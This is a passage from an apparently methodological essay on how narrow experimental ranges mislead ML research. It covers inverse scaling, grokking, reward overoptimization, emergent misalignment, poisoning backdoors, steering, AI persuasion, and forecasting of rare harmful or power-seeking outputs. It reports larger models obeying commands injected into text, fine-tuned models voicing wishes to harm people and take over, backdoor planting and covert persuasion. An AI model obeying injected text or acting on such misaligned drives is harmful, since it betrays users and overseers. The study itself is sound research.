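McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Eleven of the 99 entries won prizes. The contest models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and the largest was trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 operations. In Memo Trap, for example, models must end a well-known saying with an unusual word, and larger models more often gave the familiar ending. NeQA adds "not" to ordinary multiple-choice questions, and larger models more often answered as if the word weren't there.

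Wei, whose team had defined emergent abilities, then tested larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on four PaLM models, the largest of which used about 4.5 times the training compute of any model in the contest. These are the results for the ten tasks scored by accuracy:

| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Wei's label |
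|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 47% | 20% | 45% | 88% | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 41% | 38% | 27% | 60% | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100% | 0% | 58% | 76% | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 93% | 73% | 77% | 83% | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 55% | 34% | 31% | 40% | U-shaped |
| NeQA | 44% | 46% | 29% | 40% | U-shaped |
| Redefine | 72% | 65% | 57% | 44% | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | 50% | 50% | 36% | 37% | Inverse |
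| Pattern Match Suppression | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Inverse |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22% | 40% | 45% | 91% | Rising |

A sweep that ended at 8 billion parameters would have missed all six recoveries. A sweep that ended at 62 billion would still have missed those on Sig Figs, Memo Trap and NeQA, so the evidence for a reversal on those tasks comes from a single training run. Chance can also produce a U-shaped curve, as in Zhao's counting task, where the average over seeds fell and then rose.

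The largest model can still do poorly on a task with a U-shaped curve. The 540-billion-parameter model beats the smallest on only two of the six U-shaped tasks, Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs. McKenzie and colleagues note that the larger PaLM models still do worse than the small ones on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA. On Modus Tollens, a test of logical deduction, the right answer is always "yes", so the smallest model's perfect score may reflect a tendency to answer "yes".

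On the eleventh task, Prompt Injection, performance improves with scale and then gets worse. The model must copy or capitalize a sentence that contains a command, without obeying the command. In the contest, very small models couldn't even copy the sentence. Loss fell with scale until about 10^21 operations, then rose as larger models began to obey the commands. PaLM's smallest model was already near the low point, with a loss of 0.3, so the PaLM sweep misses the early improvement. The loss then rose to 1.8 and 2.2 before falling to 1.7 in the largest model. Wei and colleagues still classify this as inverse scaling.

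PaLM's results were a poor predictor of GPT-4's. GPT-4 did well on Into the Unknown, where performance had not recovered with scale on PaLM, but scored below chance on Memo Trap, where it had partly recovered. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 used, so its results may not belong on the same scaling curve as PaLM's.

The direction of a trend also depended on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, drawn at random for each question, performance did not keep falling with model size on any of the four inverse tasks. The trend became flat on Redefine, at 65% to 69%, and U-shaped on the other three. When they used a different example and kept it the same for every question, performance on Pattern Match Suppression fell with size again.

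Some newer models show inverse scaling too. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, in families that include Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. These problems make up about 4% to 11% of each benchmark. Some problems like these would turn up by chance in any large benchmark, and selecting problems for their downward trend makes the trend look stronger than it is.

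### Why the decline doesn't reveal the turn

Wei and colleagues tentatively suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task whose answer is wrong for the real one, such as answering a NeQA question as if the "not" were absent. In their explanation, small models can do neither task and guess, medium-sized models do the distractor and score below chance, and large models do the real task.

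As an invented example, take questions with two options. If a model does the real task with probability t, and otherwise follows the distractor with probability d or guesses, then

accuracy = t + (1 − t)(1 − d)/2

Suppose that d and t both rise along logistic curves as steep as the one in the token-budget example, with midpoints at 10^22 and 10^24 operations respectively. Accuracy is 49%, 44%, 26% and 17% at 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 operations, then rises to 50% at 10^24 and 88% at 10^25. If the midpoint for the real task were at 10^27 instead, the first three scores would change by less than 1.5 points, because the decline depends mainly on when models learn the distractor. The recovery, however, would require 1,000 times as much compute.

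### Generalization long after memorization

A model that has memorized its training data may still learn the underlying rule much later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the division table for arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around at 97. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half hardly improved for 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to a million.

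Most of the paper's experiments ended at 100,000 steps. The team extended this one and turned off weight decay to show how late generalization can begin. A researcher who stopped at the usual limit would have concluded that the model had only memorized. Stopping when validation loss got worse would have ended the run even sooner, because that loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before falling again. For another operation, x³ + xy² + y, the models never generalized within the step limit, even when trained on 95% of the table. We can't tell whether more steps would have helped.

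The delay is longer with less training data. In the task of combining permutations, when the training share was around 25% to 30% of the table, each percentage point removed raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. At that rate, a model trained on 25% of the table would take roughly five to eight times as long to generalize as one trained on 30%.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the overall size of a network's weights. Training loss is low over a wide range of sizes, but loss on new data is low only within a narrower range. A network can therefore fit its training data long before its weights reach that narrower range. Weight decay can speed this up, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Power's main example used none. Using this account, Liu's team produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.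 Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression.

Grokking therefore isn't limited to one kind of model, but Power's training conditions were far from those of large language models. At the paper's usual batch size, a million steps is about 110,000 passes through the training equations. A long plateau in validation score is not enough reason to expect sudden improvement from a language model that has seen most of its text only once.

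### In-context learning that fades

Longer training can also remove an ability. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied in-context learning, in which a model uses examples in its input without changing its parameters. They trained small transformers on sequences of labeled handwritten characters. A model could label the last character either by copying the label of a matching character in the sequence or by recalling the label from its parameters. To separate the two strategies, the team tested the models on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, where only copying works.

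In an earlier study, Chan and colleagues trained models for 500,000 steps, which was too few for in-context learning to peak, so the ability looked permanent. Singh's team trained for up to 50 million steps and saw in-context learning rise, peak and fade as the models came to rely on recall. The change did not show in the training loss, which kept falling throughout.

Deeper models were no better at keeping the ability to learn from context. The ability lasted longer when there were more kinds of characters, or when some were common and many were rare, as words are in ordinary text. Penalizing large weights seemed to prevent the fading. The models were small and trained on artificial sequences, with two seeds per setting. Large language models still learn from context after trillions of tokens, perhaps because their text is so varied, but the experiment can't show whether the ability would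 eventually fade in them.

### Pretraining that makes fine-tuning work worse

Developers often train small models far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Llama-3-8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) asked whether the extra training still helps after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its pretraining.

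One language model kept improving during pretraining up to its last checkpoint, at 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, results got worse once pretraining went beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens. The fine-tuned 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token one. A sweep that ended at 2.3 trillion tokens would have supported longer pretraining, and so would a longer sweep that tested the checkpoints only before fine-tuning.

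Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,500 when the decline began in OLMo-1B. If the start of the decline depends on this ratio, which the experiments don't establish, a 7-billion-parameter model wouldn't begin to decline until about 17.5 trillion tokens.

All the OLMo-1B copies came from one training run, so they also differed in learning rate. To remove this difference, Springer's team trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the finished parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. The perplexity after a change to the parameters is therefore

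P_after(D) = P_before(D) + damage(D)

where D is the number of pretraining tokens. The first term falls with D and the second rises, so the turn comes where the damage grows as fast as the original model improves. More noise, or a higher learning rate in fine-tuning, brought the turn forward. With very small changes, no turn appeared in the tested range, but gentle fine-tuning may also teach the model less.

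### Longer reasoning

AISI's cumulative success curves can't reveal harm from longer reasoning. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tests for it directly, using tasks on which accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer. A sweep limited to short reasoning would miss the decline. The researchers designed the tasks to produce it, so the results show that it can happen but not how common it is.

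Reasoning can help a model on one task and hurt it on another. When Wei and colleagues added reasoning steps to the example in the prompt, the largest PaLM model's score rose from 62% to 89% on NeQA but fell from 73% to 33% on Sig Figs, which asks for numbers rounded to a given number of significant figures. The scoring also changed, from comparing the probabilities of the options to checking a written answer, which may explain part of the fall. The test covers only two settings, with and without reasoning, so it can't show how much reasoning it takes for a trend to reverse.

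### Too much optimization against a reward model

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a language model learns to get high scores from a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The predictions are imperfect, so the language model can raise its score without giving better answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this by using a second, "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell.

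*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for the gold score as

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d* = e^(α/β − 1). At half that distance, the model has 85% of the maximum gain and is still improving, so a sweep that ended there would suggest that more optimization helps. At twice the peak distance, 61% of the maximum gain remains, and at 2.7 times the peak distance, the gain is zero.

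Researchers can use the formula to estimate the peak before reaching it, because R/d is a straight line when plotted against ln d, but a small change in a measured score can move the estimate a lot. If the gold score is 1.0 at d = 1 and 1.6 at d = 2, the predicted peak is at d = 11.8. If the second score were 1.65, only 3% higher, the predicted peak would be at d = 19.3.

The choice of formula matters even more. According to the 2024 paper, a quadratic in d fits its data about as well. A quadratic through the original two scores peaks at d = 3. The two formulas fit similarly when the data cover the whole curve, but they give very different peaks when the data cover only the rising side.

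The 2024 paper, judging quality with GPT-4, also found over-optimization in methods that train no separate reward model. The effect therefore doesn't depend on one synthetic setup, though GPT-4's judgments are also only a substitute for people's. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study found no explicit law for the effect of preference dataset size, so a peak measured with one dataset doesn't show where the peak would be with a larger one.

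### Which turns can researchers predict?

| Reversal | Where researchers observed it | Can early runs locate the turn? |
|---|---|---|
| Double descent | Image classifiers, small translation models, simpler statistical models | Roughly, from how many examples the model can fit |
| Inverse scaling that recovers | Models with up to 540 billion parameters | No |
| Grokking | Mostly small models and artificial tasks | Partly, from how the delay grows as data shrink |
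| Fading in-context learning | Small models, artificial sequences | No |
| Over-long pretraining | A real model with 1 billion parameters, and smaller ones | Possibly, by measuring improvement and damage separately |
| Harm from longer reasoning | Tasks designed to show it | No |
| Reward over-optimization | Language models with substitute judges | Only if the formula is right |

Even for double descent, the prediction is approximate, because Nakkiran and colleagues have no precise rule for how far from the threshold a model must be before extra size reliably helps. To forecast the harm from over-long pretraining, a developer could add noise to a model's early checkpoints and extrapolate the drop in performance, but Springer's team didn't test such a forecast on a large model.

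The recoveries on PaLM don't justify expecting every decline to reverse. McKenzie and colleagues chose tasks whose answers people agree on, and many are easy for people, so a capable enough model should be able to do them. They also chose only tasks on which scores fell in the contest. Once a score has fallen to zero, as on Pattern Match Suppression, any later change will look like a recovery.

Performance also recovers only if something eventually outweighs the cause of the decline. For distractors and misleading examples, a better grasp of the real task could outweigh it. McKenzie's team finds it harder to predict what will happen when models imitate human errors or prefer memorized text to instructions, because both behaviors help a model predict its training data. They cite a study in which models ten times as large memorized roughly 19% more of their training data, and greater size alone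 gives no reason to expect that trend to reverse.

A recovery may not last. As the largest Anthropic model in the contest trained, its accuracy on the Resisting Correction task fell, recovered, and then fell again near the end of the run.

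## How do narrow ranges mislead studies of model behavior?

In some experiments on model behavior, researchers expose a model to something, such as examples in the prompt, bad training data or persuasive text, and measure how often a behavior follows. Too little exposure can make the behavior look impossible, and too much can damage the model so badly that the behavior seems to vanish. Results can also depend on settings nobody varied, as in the linguistic comparisons that Ning and colleagues repeated.

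### Examples in the prompt

Emergent misalignment means that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then expressed a wish to harm people and take over the world. The effect did not appear when the team put examples in the prompt instead of training on them. Later that year, Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in the prompt could also cause it.

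*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) collects results from earlier studies, which suggest that the topic of the examples, rather than their number, explains what Betley's team found. In Afonin's experiments, medical and security examples led to misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time, while insecure code led to none. Betley's main experiments used insecure code, so the two studies seem to agree on that topic. Chua and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B: about 42% of its answers were misaligned after medical data and none after insecure code.

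The range could still matter, because a topic with a weaker effect may simply need more examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe the probability p that a model shows a behavior as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + γ·N^(1−α) + a·m

N is the number of examples in the prompt, and b reflects the model's initial tendency. γ sets how much the examples count, and α makes each further example count for less. The last term is the effect of steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal activations (the numbers passing between its layers) with strength m. Here are some invented values, with b = −6 and α = 0.5:

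| Examples in the prompt | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong topic (γ = 1) | 1.8% | 12% | 88% | almost 100% |
| Weak topic (γ = 0.5) | 0.7% | 1.8% | 12% | 88% |
| Weak topic, with steering that adds 2 | 4.7% | 12% | 50% | 98% |

When the examples are half as strong, the model needs four times as many. A researcher who stopped at 16 examples would think the weak topic almost harmless. The last row shows that a small second dose can have a large effect near the middle of the curve and little effect at either end.

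In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions of when a behavior would become more likely than not closely matched the measurements (a correlation of 0.97). However, Bigelow and colleagues chose datasets they expected the model to master within 128 examples, and the examples displayed the same behavior that the test measured. Emergent misalignment has to spread from one topic to others, so it may not follow this curve. The topic is the better explanation for the results so far, but finding no effect from insecure code at one number of examples doesn't rule out an effect at a larger number.

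The choice of test questions also affects the measured rate of misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley's eight selected questions gave a rate of 20%, while 48 preregistered questions gave 6%. If the effect of examples in the prompt shrank in the same proportion, a rate of 2% would become 0.6%, and a sample of 100 answers would contain no misaligned ones 55% of the time. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies still use Betley's evaluation method, and that its rates also depend on the judge and on the thresholds for counting an answer as misaligned.

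### Model size and training length

Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 open models, using 5,400 coding examples and two random seeds. They counted a model as misaligned only if training on insecure code made it significantly worse than training on secure code. The effect was consistent in just two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, and appeared with one seed in three others. A study of only smaller models would have found an inconsistent effect or none.

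Misalignment also came late in training. In one run, the largest model showed no significant effect after 8 of 40 steps, when it had already acquired 93% of the coding skill, but its answers then became much more misaligned. Someone who stopped at step 8 would have concluded that the training data were harmless. The paper recommends that developers stop there to avoid the misalignment, but a small effect may already be present at that point. The unaffected models went through the data only once, so longer training might misalign them too.

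The apparent size threshold may also be specific to Schreiber and Goldstein's test. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, trained four Qwen models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code. The models then gave harmful, coherent answers to 12% to 22% of the requests in a standard safety test, compared with less than 2% before the training. That test consists of direct requests for harmful help, whereas in Schreiber and Goldstein's test models complete neutral sentences. Cao's team compared each model with its original version, not with one trained on secure code, so some of the increase may come from fine-tuning of any kind.

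### The share of bad training data

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) varied the share of wrong answers in GPT-4o's fine-tuning data. Each dataset had 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were wrong. In finance, health and law, broader misalignment became noticeable only when more than 75% of the examples were wrong, so the threshold lies between 75% and 90%. In coding, broader misalignment wasn't noticeable at any share tested.

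The paper concludes that 10% wrong data is enough to make a model much less safe, which contradicts these results. The baseline may have caused the confusion. The graphs show the original GPT-4o as the model with 100% correct data, although it was not fine-tuned. The difference between it and the model trained on 90% correct data therefore combines the effect of the wrong examples with the effect of fine-tuning itself. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 correct examples would separate the two. The sweep also lacks a dataset with only wrong examples, which for code would be the closest match to Betley's experiment.

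Since every dataset was the same size, the share and the number of wrong examples rose together. The threshold could be a share of 75% to 90% or a count of 4,500 to 5,400 wrong examples. In a dataset of 60,000 examples, that count would be 7.5% to 9%.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, added malicious documents to the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An attack needed about the same number of documents whether the model trained on 6 billion tokens or 260 billion, so the share of the data that had to be malicious fell about 43-fold. Researchers who measured that share only on the smallest dataset and applied it to the largest would have badly underestimated the risk.

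These attacks plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, which ordinary documents may do little to counteract. Correct medical answers compete directly with wrong ones, so the share of wrong answers may matter more for emergent misalignment. Researchers could test this by varying the dataset's size while keeping that share constant.

### Steering that destroys coherence

With steering, the behavior can disappear at both ends of the range of strengths. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code and measured how its activations differed from the original model's on the same prompts. They then multiplied the average difference by a chosen strength and added the result to the original model's activations. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it was harmful and scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence.

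For Qwen3.5-27B, the misalignment rate was 0.32% at steering strength 1, 37.38% at 2.5, 12.78% at 3 and zero at 5. A sweep of only strengths 1 and 5 would have found almost no misalignment, and one that started at 2.5 would have suggested that stronger steering makes a model safer. The rate fell because the model could no longer write coherently. Its average coherence dropped from 94 at strength 1 to 4 at strength 5, where only 4 of 313 answers passed the coherence test. Even if all four had been harmful, the misalignment rate would have been 1.3%.

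Cao's team warns against treating this as a return to safe behavior. The share of coherent answers that are harmful would be a fairer measure, but four coherent answers are too few to estimate it. Even if half of all coherent answers were harmful, there would be a 6% chance that all four would be harmless.

The choice of strength also affects comparisons between methods. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave a rate of 19.81% on the same test, so in this sweep, steering at strength 2.5 looks worse than fine-tuning, while steering at strength 3 looks better. The paper's main comparison, also at strength 3, gives steering a rate of 23%. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between this and the sweep's 12.78%, so the two experiments probably differed in some other setting.

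*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) partly solves this problem in its search over internal features, which are directions in a model's activations that often correspond to recognizable concepts. For each of 40 promising features, the researchers tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the highest one at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. But they had picked the 40 from 1,000 candidates using a single strength, 0.4, so the search could have missed a feature that takes effect only at 0.6, or one that already makes the model incoherent at 0.4.

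Strengths from different studies aren't comparable. This search measured strength relative to the typical size of the activations, while Cao's team used multiples of the change caused by fine-tuning, so a safe limit of 1 in one study doesn't carry over to the other. The usable range can also vary within one study. Bigelow and colleagues found that their S-curve held for strengths between −3 and 3 for some personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for others.

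### Persuasion

A study of political persuasion could vary the size of the model, the length of the exchange or the number of weeks. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, varied model size, using 24 language models to write 720 messages on ten US political issues and testing the messages on 25,982 people. Returns to size diminished sharply, and the leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth their size or smaller. Larger models seemed to do better only because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. A model that already does both has no room to improve on either, so the team expected larger models to add little to the persuasiveness of single messages.

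A later study by Hackenburg and colleagues found a different result for conversations. Nearly 77,000 people each talked with one of 19 models, and each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Returns diminish here too, but three more tenfold increases would add almost 5 points if the trend held, which could matter in a close election.

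The amount of information in a conversation may matter more than model size. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a British policy before and after a text conversation of up to ten turns. Elite debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points.

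The AI then had to write at human speed and length, with about 51 words per reply instead of nearly 300 and a typical wait of 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Because the experiment limited both together, it can't show which matters more. Still, a test of single messages, however many model sizes it covered, would barely detect an advantage that depends on delivering a lot of information over several replies.

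Coaching was also tested over a narrow range. It increased the debaters' effect by an estimated 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the experiment couldn't establish whether it helped. After coaching, the debaters wrote about ten more words per message, which closed only a small part of the gap with the AI. Much longer training might help more, but typing speed would probably still limit them.

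More time doesn't necessarily mean more persuasion either. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second and third used an ordinary chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

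The number of weeks is a poor measure of how many arguments a person sees. Someone who rarely mentions economic policy might see only a few covert arguments in two months, while someone in an open conversation sees many at once. The chatbot is also open about its aim in only one condition, so the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the number of arguments.

The eight-week figure doesn't show how the effect would develop, either. If the effect kept growing at the same rate, covert persuasion would take about 85 weeks to match the open conversation, but it could level off or fade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. Their conclusion is reasonable for people who use a chatbot for other things, but less so for people who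 choose to discuss politics with one.

### Zero cases in a thousand

For rare behavior, the number of samples limits what an experiment can detect. Suppose that a developer checks 1,000 answers and finds no dangerous ones. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 samples the bound is about 0.3%, so the test can't rule out 30,000 failures in 10 million uses, though the true number may be far lower or even zero. To bring the bound down to ten failures in 10 million uses, the developer would need about 3 million samples with no failures.

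The calculation also assumes that the samples represent real use. If a few unusual prompts cause most of the failures, a small test will probably miss them.

### Forecasts from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a prompt produces harmful output, which gives more information than checking whether one answer is harmful. They can calculate the probability of a specific harmful text from the model's token probabilities, even if that text never appears in a sample.

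They then use extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, to estimate how the riskiest prompt gets worse as the number of prompts grows. If p is the highest probability expected among n prompts, their formula amounts to

−ln p = c·n^(−k)

The constants c and k come from fitting a straight line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test, after a log transformation. In the invented example below, −ln p falls by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts.

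| Number of prompts | Highest probability of harmful output | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see nothing harmful. But the probabilities still show that the worst prompt is becoming more dangerous, and how quickly.

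The main test of the method covered instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 prompts for each. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 72% across all combinations of test size and forecast size. Underestimates are the worse error for safety, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

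Over all settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The accurate 72% were off by at most a factor of ten, so the rest must have been off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. The absolute errors averaged less than 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny, but even a very low probability matters when millions of people use a model.

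The team also forecast how often different system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.14 when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned option more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

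Jones and colleagues checked the formula only for forecasts up to 1,000 times the number of prompts tested. They did not check whether it holds for a 10,000-fold increase, such as from 1,000 prompts to 10 million uses. They also drew the test prompts and forecast prompts from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts when an attempt fails, so they may find a dangerous one much sooner than the formula predicts.

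## How should the range, spacing and stopping point be chosen?

A researcher has to decide which claim to test before choosing the values, because no range is wide enough for every claim. Pilot runs, tuning, repeats and the stopping point come next, in that order, because each depends on the steps before it.

### State the claim and its range

*BudgetBench* (2026), a protocol for comparing how AI agents store and look up information under token limits, asks researchers to tie every claim to a task, a model, a budget and an estimate of uncertainty. It would be too vague to claim that the best method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. A better claim would be that, for one named model, documents of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens and a budget of 2,000 tokens, RAG is more accurate than cutting the documents short. The researcher then knows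 which documents and budgets to test.

A claim that a curve has flattened also needs a margin, the largest change that still counts as no change. *BudgetBench* recommends fixing the margin in advance and using an equivalence test, because an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that two results match. Smaller margins require more attempts. Even if a model solves exactly half its tasks at each of two budgets, in separate attempts, it takes about 540 attempts per budget to show that the true difference is under 5 percentage points, and about 13,500 to show that it is under 1 point.

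In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, DeepSeek v4 Flash scored only 0.9 points higher with a spending cap of $4.20 than with one of $2.10. This small gain doesn't establish a plateau, because the interval for the difference ran from −4.9 to +6.9 points, so doubling the budget could have added almost 7 points.

### Run a coarse pilot with anchors

A pilot sweep is meant to find where the result changes. Five values, each ten times the last, cover four factors of ten. This even spacing on a logarithmic axis makes sense when nobody knows in advance which factor of ten contains the change.

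The pilot also needs anchors, which are results with a known meaning. A zero dose shows what the procedure does without the thing under study. The study that put wrong answers into GPT-4o's training data lacked a proper zero-dose condition. The other common anchor is chance level, which separates guessing from other failures, such as answering in the wrong format. At the top of the range, the researcher should look for the value where training diverges or the answers become incoherent, because results beyond it are weak evidence about the behavior under study.

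### Keep the best value away from the edges

Suppose that a team compares two training methods at learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001, then adds 0.003 and 0.01. These losses are invented:

| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 3.27 | **3.21** | 3.25 | 3.38 | 3.90 |
| Method B | 3.41 | 3.33 | 3.26 | **3.18** | 3.24 |

With three values, A beats B by 0.05 nats, but B's loss is still falling at the highest rate tried. With the two extra values, the range includes B's optimum, and B wins by 0.03 nats. Extending the range of weight decay reversed the comparison between diffusion and autoregressive models in the same way.

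Google's tuning guide recommends plotting the result of every run against each hyperparameter to see whether the best runs cluster near an edge of the range. Widening the range doesn't always help. If every run above some learning rate diverges and the best runs lie just below it, the model may have a stability problem that prevents training at higher rates. The team should then fix the instability before comparing methods.

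The same example shows how close together the values need to be. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly

L = L* + k·d²

where L* is the lowest loss and d is the distance from the best learning rate in factors of ten. If neighboring values are s factors of ten apart, the best rate is at most s/2 from a tested one, so the spacing costs at most k·s²/4. For method A, k is about 0.2. Tenfold spacing could therefore leave A up to 0.05 nats above its best loss, which is more than B's lead. With threefold spacing the cost is at most about 0.0125, so a finer grid wouldn't put A back in front.

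Noise could still affect the comparison. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.006 nats across seeds, as in the 72-run experiment described earlier, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.0085. B's lead is 3.5 times that, but choosing the best of five runs favors runs that did well by chance. The team should rerun both winners with new seeds and compare only the new results.

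This boundary check works for settings that have a best value. More parameters or a higher token budget usually help, so the best result will almost always be at the upper edge of the sweep. For these settings, the researcher needs to measure how steeply results are still improving at that edge or, for agents, the share of attempts that hit the cap.

### Retune the nuisance settings at each value

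For the simplest design, Google's tuning guide recommends a separate search over the nuisance hyperparameters for each value of the swept variable. The searches may need different ranges, even for settings with the same name. For example, good learning rates for Adam typically differ by orders of magnitude from those for Nesterov momentum, a variant of gradient descent. The guide also recommends checking the loss curves of the best runs. If the loss is still falling when training ends, the sweep is truncated in training length too.

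A grid is a poor way to search over many settings. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, describe nine runs that vary two settings, only one of which matters. A three-by-three grid tests three values of the important setting and repeats each three times, while nine random draws test nine different values. In their experiments with small image classifiers, eight random draws matched or beat grids that averaged 100 runs. Only one to four of the seven settings had much effect on any one dataset, and these differed between datasets, though the learning rate always mattered.

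Random search also needs a sensible range, because a wide range can do worse than a narrow one when the budget is small. When Bergstra and Bengio added image preprocessing options to the search space, many of them harmful, random search needed 32 draws to beat the grids consistently. With 64 or more draws, the larger space gave better models than the smaller one.

Even spacing is usually better than random sampling for the swept variable itself. Bergstra and Bengio acknowledge that grids are reliable in one or two dimensions. Eight random values on a log scale across a 10,000-fold range leave a largest gap of about 18-fold on average, counting the gaps at either end of the range, while adjacent values in an evenly spaced set of eight are 3.7-fold apart.

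For exploration, Google prefers quasi-random search, which spreads the trials more evenly than random sampling does. It recommends Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to pick promising settings, only once researchers know which hyperparameters matter and over what ranges. Starting with a search that concentrates on promising settings can make a comparison unfair, because it may stop testing one of the methods too early, perhaps because that method's first few learning rates were bad.

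### Divide the runs between values and seeds

Suppose a team can do 24 runs over a parameter range spanning four factors of ten. It could test 3 values with 8 seeds each, 8 values with 3 seeds each, or 24 values with 1 seed each. In the table, σ is the standard deviation between seeds, and the slope is the change in the result per tenfold increase in the parameter.

| Design | Gap between neighbors | Standard error of a straight-line slope | Chance of seeing both outcomes at a value where 30% of runs fail |
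|---|---|---|---|
| 3 values, 8 seeds | 100-fold | 0.13σ | 94% |
| 8 values, 3 seeds | 3.7-fold | 0.16σ | 63% |
| 24 values, 1 seed | 1.5-fold | 0.17σ | 0% |

All three designs measure an average trend about equally well if the trend is a straight line. The design with three values is slightly better because it puts more of the runs at the ends of the range, but it gives almost no way to check that the trend is straight.

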